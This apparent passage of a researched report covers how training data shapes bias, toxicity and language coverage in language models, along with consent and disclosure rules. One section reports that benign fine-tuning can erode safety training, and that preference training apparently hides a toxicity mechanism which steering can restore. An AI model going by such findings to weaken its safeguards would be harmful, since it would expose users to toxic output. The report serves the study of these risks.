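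Training data can also be balanced without deleting anything. Trhlik and colleagues copied every sentence that contained a gendered word and reversed the gender in the copy, which made their corpus 59% larger. If "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times in the original corpus, the enlarged corpus has 100 of each, and a model that predicts it as well as possible will give the two words equal probability. Stereotype scores fell clearly, and the result held across four random seeds. Adding copies of random sentences instead lowered the scores only slightly.

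In a more elaborate version, a language model rewrote the corpus, swapping references to race and gender at random. This lowered the scores further and slightly improved language skills, as had happened in an earlier and much more expensive experiment with RoBERTa. Swapping works well for pronouns and job titles, but it can produce false history, such as a suffragette movement led by men. It also adds no text written by people from under-represented groups.

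### What later training hides

Post-training changes a model's output more than what it has learned. One sign of this is that OLMo 2's stereotype scores stayed stable through post-training. *Safety Pretraining* provides another. After ordinary safety training, all its models refused most harmful requests. Training on harmless mathematics problems then nearly quadrupled the rate at which the standard model complied with such requests. The rate changed much less in the models trained from the start on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

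Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Andrew Lee and colleagues found that preference training left a model's mechanism for producing toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it. Shifting the model's internal numbers in one direction brought the toxicity back.

How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. People who use a chatbot through a company's website can't, so a well-hidden tendency may never affect them. But anyone can retrain a model with downloadable weights, and a firm that adapts one to answer questions about invoices could weaken its safety training without noticing.

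Hidden associations can also surface without further training, when a prompt differs from those the developer anticipated. For example, the retrained GPT-3 showed bias against people with Muslim names, and later models showed bias against speakers of African American English. Safety training that covers only obvious wording gives the least protection to people whom a model identifies through indirect cues, such as a name or dialect.

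Post-training does help somewhat. In the 4chan experiment, preference training more than halved one toxicity score for the model trained on the most suitable amount of toxic text. Most people see only a model's answers, so they benefit when those answers contain fewer insults.

### Detoxification and dialect

Early detoxification methods had a serious side effect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four of these methods on GPT-2. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic words as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

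The researchers tested the methods that change the model's predictions by measuring perplexity, or how badly the model predicts a text, on non-toxic tweets. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the study calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The effect on African American English was larger still. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in that dialect as on the same tweets in White-Aligned English. Under the strongest steering, it was almost 400 times as high. No developer would use such an extreme setting in a product, but the gap grew steadily as the steering became stronger.

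Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare continuations from the original and detoxified models. The crowdworkers found the detoxified models less toxic, but also found that they strayed from the subject more often when the opening was in African American English. Given the start of a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, one detoxified model continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

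This happened because all four methods learned what counts as toxic from labelled online comments, so they inherited the usual bias of toxicity classifiers against words like "gay". The people who label such comments also often don't know the dialect and mistake it for rudeness.

Welbl and colleagues found the same problem in their larger model, whether they steered the output or filtered the corpus. Their methods made the model worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, even when the text was positive.

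Developers have since moved from these methods to post-training on example conversations and preferences, so the 2021 figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. But Deas and colleagues later found a similar bias against the dialect in corpus filters, and Mire and colleagues found one in reward models. Neither study repeats the 2021 test on a current chatbot, but a developer could do so fairly easily by measuring how well a model predicts harmless text in each dialect before and after post-training.

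### What the leading laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't tell which of these methods the leading developers use, or how well those methods work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several of these developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

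Older models were somewhat better documented. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models released up to early 2023. All used some form of quality filter, but only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) used a toxicity filter. If quality filters raise toxic output, as the study suggests, most of these developers may have made their base models slightly more toxic without knowing it.

The lack of detail matters because filtering and post-training fail in different ways, and users who see only polite answers can't tell which one a company relied on. The main risk of heavy filtering is that the chatbot will fail to recognise abuse or to understand people who write in a minority dialect. With post-training, the risk is that slurs will return when someone retrains the model or words a prompt unusually.

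## Can the missing languages and communities be added?

Developers can repeat the text they have in small languages during training, search the web for more, or pay people to record and write new material. Repetition and better searching have measurably improved models, mostly in languages that already have a fair amount of text online. For more than a thousand other languages, most of what crawlers find comes from the Bible and Wikipedia. The largest plan to fill that gap, which the Gates Foundation announced in September 2026, is so far only a pledge.

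### Giving small languages more weight

A developer can change the balance between languages without collecting anything. The usual method takes each language's share of the corpus, *p*, raises it to a power *a* between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new share of language *i* = *p*ᵢ^*a* ÷ Σ *p*ⱼ^*a*

Suppose a corpus is 99% English and 1% Tamil. Raising each share to the power 0.3 turns 0.99 into 0.997 and 0.01 into 0.251. After rescaling, English makes up 80% of the training text and Tamil 20%. If the model trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains, it repeats the Tamil text about 20 times and leaves about a fifth of the English text unused.

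| Power | Tamil's share of training | Passes through the Tamil text | English text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 81% |
| 0 (equal shares) | 50% | 50 | 51% |

Developers call this temperature sampling because the same formula, with *a* = 1/*T*, controls randomness when a model generates text. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several well-known multilingual models. Google's multilingual BERT used a temperature of 1.43 (a power of 0.7), and Meta's XLM-R and Google's mT5 used 3.33 (a power of 0.3). The method is still in use. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Southeast Asian languages, applies it mildly, reducing English's share of the text from 94.3% to 89.7%.

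Real corpora are far more lopsided than 99 to 1. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. Sampling with a power of 0.3 reduces that ratio to about 31 to 1, but over a typical training run it also repeats the smallest languages' text more than 100 times.

### What repetition costs

A model that trains on the same pages too often overfits, which means it starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new text in that language. Chung and colleagues looked for overfitting in Yoruba at three model sizes. The smallest model showed no sign of it, the middle one a little, and the largest clear signs. The smallest model also overfitted when it was trained for longer. Earlier studies of sampling used smaller models or shorter runs, so they may have missed the problem. Memorised pages are also a privacy risk, since a model may repeat personal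 details from them.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, give a formula for how repeated text loses value. If a language has *U* tokens of distinct text and the model trains on *D* tokens of it, counting repeats, then:

effective text = *U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) ÷ λ]

The researchers estimate λ from experiments, and a higher λ means that repeated text loses its value faster. However many times the model sees the text, all the passes together can never be worth more than 1 + 1/λ times the original. If λ were 0.25, for example, 20 passes would be worth about as much as one pass through five times as much fresh text, and further passes would add almost nothing.

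Chung and colleagues propose UniMax, a method that limits how many times each language's text is repeated in training. It divides the token budget starting with the smallest language, and each language gets an equal share of what remains, up to its limit. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, a limit of four passes, and three languages with 1, 10 and 1,000 billion tokens of text, the smallest language gets 4 billion. An equal split of the remaining 96 billion would give the second language 48 billion, but its limit is 40 billion, so it gets 40 billion and the largest gets the other 56 billion. On questions that native speakers had written in nine languages, models trained with UniMax did better than models trained with temperature sampling, and the advantage held as the models grew.

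### Competition between languages

Extra training on one language leaves less for the others, and they all share the model's parameters. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers raised the sampling temperature from 1.43 to 3.33, which gives small languages a larger share of the training. Perplexity improved by 9% for the small language tested and worsened by 13% for one of the large ones. The team also tried UniMax, another sampling method, and then gave up on boosting small languages because it was "more concerned with the high-resource languages". A company whose customers mostly write in large languages has the same incentive to favor those languages.

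The effect of competition between languages depends on how evenly a developer divides the training text among them. Longpre and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and estimated what a model would need to support four times as many languages, each with an equal share of the text, without getting worse at any of them. It would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, so training would take nearly four times as much computation. Each language would need 32% less text, because the model applies some of what it learns in one language to others.

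Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding languages in their natural proportions did almost no harm to performance in English. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The loss on English text was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they instead raised the proportions to the power of 0.3, which gives smaller languages more weight, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute this rise partly to the poor quality of text in the smallest languages.

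The result is less encouraging for those languages than it sounds, because in natural proportions the last 200 languages make up a tiny part of the training. The model could hardly learn them from so little text, or get worse at the other languages because of them.

The same study suggests that a large amount of English does little harm by itself. With the non-English text fixed at 90 billion tokens, adding English until it made up 60% of the mix barely affected performance in the other languages. So a model's Tamil is limited mainly by a shortage of Tamil text. But the tests measured only text prediction and answers to exam-style questions, so they would not detect a model that writes correct Tamil while assuming American habits.

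### Mislabelled text

In December 2024, Common Crawl started its Web Languages Project, in which volunteers contribute the addresses of websites in neglected languages. One address can lead to thousands of pages, but Common Crawl does not report how much text the project has added.

Finding a page in a small language is only useful if software recognises the language, and it often doesn't. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022), 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five popular datasets. Fifteen collections contained no correct sentences, and fewer than half the sentences were correct in 87.

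| Dataset | Collections checked | Fewer than half correct | Correct, each language counting equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

The first three datasets pair sentences with translations, so a sentence could also fail because its translation was wrong. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary text from Common Crawl. Someone who sampled OSCAR at random would find 99% of it correct, so they would probably not notice that seven of the 51 collections contained nothing usable.

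Volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections, so the figures don't describe a typical language. The figures may still overstate the data's quality, because single words and menu text counted as correct if they were in the right language. The errors were easy to find. Volunteers who didn't know a language could often judge its sample with a dictionary and a web search. Checking a collection with no text in the right language could take under two minutes.

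The cause is the same arithmetic that makes hate detectors unreliable. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a given language, and a detector finds 90% of those pages but wrongly includes 0.006% of the others. In a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, it finds 19,800 of the 22,000 pages in that language and adds about 132,000 wrong ones, so only 13% of the resulting collection is in the right language.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that false-alarm rate as the average for GlotLID, one of the best detectors. More than 80 volunteers labelled the CommonLID dataset, 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, to give developers realistic test material. Most earlier tests used clean text, such as professional translations. GlotLID scored 96.5 out of 100 on one of those but 68.6 on CommonLID, counting only languages it is designed to recognise. CLD2, the detector behind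 Common Crawl's language counts, scored highest at 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the 109 languages.

Large language models don't solve the problem of identifying which language a page is in. In a comparison that combined several test sets, GPT-5 scored 66.6 on African languages, while GlotLID, a dedicated language identification model, scored 90.6. GPT-5 also needs far more computing power per page.

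CommonLID is also limited by its reliance on existing language detectors. The researchers used them to pick out likely web pages because they could not ask volunteers to read pages at random until one turned up in their own language. As a result, languages that no detector recognises were almost impossible to include, and some volunteers ran out of pages to label. Building a better detector for a language requires examples of it, which are hard to find on the web without a detector.

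### What newer corpora contain

Newer multilingual corpora are much larger and somewhat cleaner. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots and adjusted the filters to each language. A rule against unusually long words that works for English could delete ordinary German. For many small languages, it also removed pages that had none of the language's distinctive words, since text in a larger, related language sometimes made up over 90% of what had been collected for the smaller one.

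In tests with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on a single language, FineWeb2 produced a better model than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. This is the clearest measured gain from better use of the web, but all 14 are major languages, and even the least resourced are ones like Swahili and Telugu. Corpora that specialists built for a single language sometimes did better than FineWeb2.

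FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 1,226 of them have more than 100 documents, and only 203 have at least 10,000. In about 70% of all the combinations (1,320), more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Much of the text is also translated from other languages. A model trained on such a collection may learn a language's grammar, but it will learn little about how the people who speak it argue, joke or describe their neighbours.

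*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) adds old crawls from the Internet Archive to Common Crawl's. The resulting corpus has about 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2. It has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, about twice FineWeb2's 1.5 billion. Fluent readers checked random samples in 23 of the languages. In most of these, including French and Hindi, under 5% of documents were in the wrong language. The estimate was 4% to 11% for Yoruba and 66% to 75% for Bosnian. Most of the misidentified documents in the Bosnian collection were in Serbian, which is close enough to Bosnian that the damage may be small.

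Even 3.2 billion tokens is too little to train a good model from scratch. Longpre and colleagues found that for budgets below about 144 billion tokens, further training an existing multilingual model usually worked better. A Basque model built this way would inherit whatever the original model had learned from English.

Some dataset builders use machine translation to make up for the shortage of text in under-represented languages. Oepen and colleagues, for instance, translate high-quality English documents into these languages. This gives a model more text in each language to learn from, but the translations don't reflect the experience of that language's speakers.

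### Collecting text and speech outside the web

Small amounts of carefully made text can help a lot. In 2022, David Adelani and colleagues collected translations of news articles in 16 African languages. They found that the most effective way to adapt an existing model to new languages, or from religious text to news, was to train it further on a few thousand good sentences. But translation is a narrow task, and a chatbot can't learn about farming or medicine from a few thousand sentences.

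Many languages are spoken much more than written, so other projects record speech. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio covering every district in India, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). Collecting by district should capture dialects that a web crawler would miss. At 150 words a minute, 150,000 hours would yield about 1.35 billion words if fully transcribed. That is a very large collection for training a speech recogniser but a small one for pretraining a language model, where English corpora run to trillions of tokens.

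In 2024 the French company Pleias released Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, including books, newspapers, government documents and scientific papers. It shows that a developer can assemble a large corpus without relying on unlicensed web pages. But it favours languages whose books libraries have scanned, and the older books contain the prejudices of their time. Its makers built a separate toxicity classifier for historical text because existing ones were designed for modern comments.

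The coalition that the Gates Foundation announced on 21 September 2026 is meant to coordinate work like this. Its 60 members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Mozilla Data Collective and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The aim, according to Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), is that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages will be able to use AI in their own language and voice.

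The coalition's members promise open datasets, tests to measure progress, and working tools. They have not set a minimum accuracy for a language to count as covered, and they will decide the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but that money was for health, education and farming generally. Neither Meta nor any of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models is a member, which matters because local developers often build on those models.

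Language models need better coverage of some languages. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". The foundation has also warned that if a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could translate this as "thrown away water".

### Communities that share a large language

Almost all of this work is organised by language, so it does little for groups that write in English but produce less text than others. Temperature sampling needs a label on every page, and software can't label pages by their authors' age or disability. Labelling pages by dialect has gone badly, with native speakers rejecting most of the web texts that a classifier had identified as African American Language.

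Some people describe themselves on their websites' "about" pages, which Lucy and colleagues used to audit filters. A developer could use these pages to find sites by retired teachers or home carers and give those sites more weight in training. This would reach only people who have a website and state such facts on it. Choosing people by where they live and recording their speech, as Project Vaani does, could reach the others, but it costs far more per word.

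### Consent and ownership

Some communities don't want to be included on the terms developers offer. The best-known case is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser and has refused to give the data to large technology companies. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori, which Te Hiku's staff described as a form of colonisation.

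They argue that a company takes a language from people whom governments once punished for speaking it, then sells it back to them as a service. The people who supplied the speech have no say in what the company builds or how well it treats the language. The company may also use their work to compete with local firms. On this view, adding a language to a corpus can be extractive even if the resulting model works well.

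The case for sharing is also strong. Māori speakers use mainstream products anyway, and a model trained without good recordings will learn from bad ones. An open dataset also helps small local developers, who can't afford to collect their own. Te Hiku has shown that a community can build a useful tool for one task by itself, but most communities don't have the resources to pretrain a large general model.

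Existing rules give a language community little control. Copyright belongs to individual authors and publishers, and a site owner can use robots.txt to keep crawlers off one site, but neither lets a people such as the Māori decide together how text in their language is used. Common Crawl runs an opt-out registry, and Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, reports that Common Crawl is helping to develop a technical standard for stating how others may use a site's content, but these tools also work site by site.

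Models may lose little general knowledge when developers respect websites' refusals to be crawled. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper in which obeying robots.txt left models' general knowledge almost unchanged. This probably doesn't hold for small languages, where a single newspaper can be a large part of all the text.

Other organisations are trying to offer better terms. Mozilla Data Collective lets communities upload datasets and set conditions for their use. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that training on scraped text was AI's "original sin". African researchers designed the Nwulite Obodo licence so that users in developing countries can use data freely and users in rich countries give something in return. CommonLID offered co-authorship to volunteers who labelled at least 100 documents, but the people who wrote the web pages got nothing.

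The Gates coalition has yet to settle this conflict. *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the Gates Foundation text that members signed, promises both to release data under open licences and to respect consent and "data sovereignty", a community's right to control its own data. An ordinary open licence lets anyone use the data for anything, permanently. A community that signs one can't later stop a company whose product it dislikes from using its recordings, so the coalition will have to either let some communities keep their data closed or ask them to give up control.

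### What developers must disclose

A community can't object to the use of its text, or show that its text is missing, unless it knows what a model trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone offering a general-purpose model there, including developers of open models, to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

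The Commission's template requires developers to state the approximate amount of text, describe the languages it covers, and name the main public datasets. Large companies must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. All developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, which includes some hate speech.

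This is more than most leading developers have disclosed voluntarily, but it wouldn't be enough to repeat the audits of open corpora. A company can list Tamil as one of its languages without saying what share of the text is in Tamil, and it doesn't have to report how much hateful text the filters left in or whose writing they removed. Since January 2026, California has also required a summary of training datasets, but not a breakdown by language.

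The list of domains may be the most useful part. If a large company scraped 34 million domains, about as many as Common Crawl covers in a single crawl, the top tenth would be 3.4 million. That would probably be enough for a broadcaster with thousands of pages in Māori to find its site there, but probably not for a retired teacher with a few dozen posts about age discrimination.
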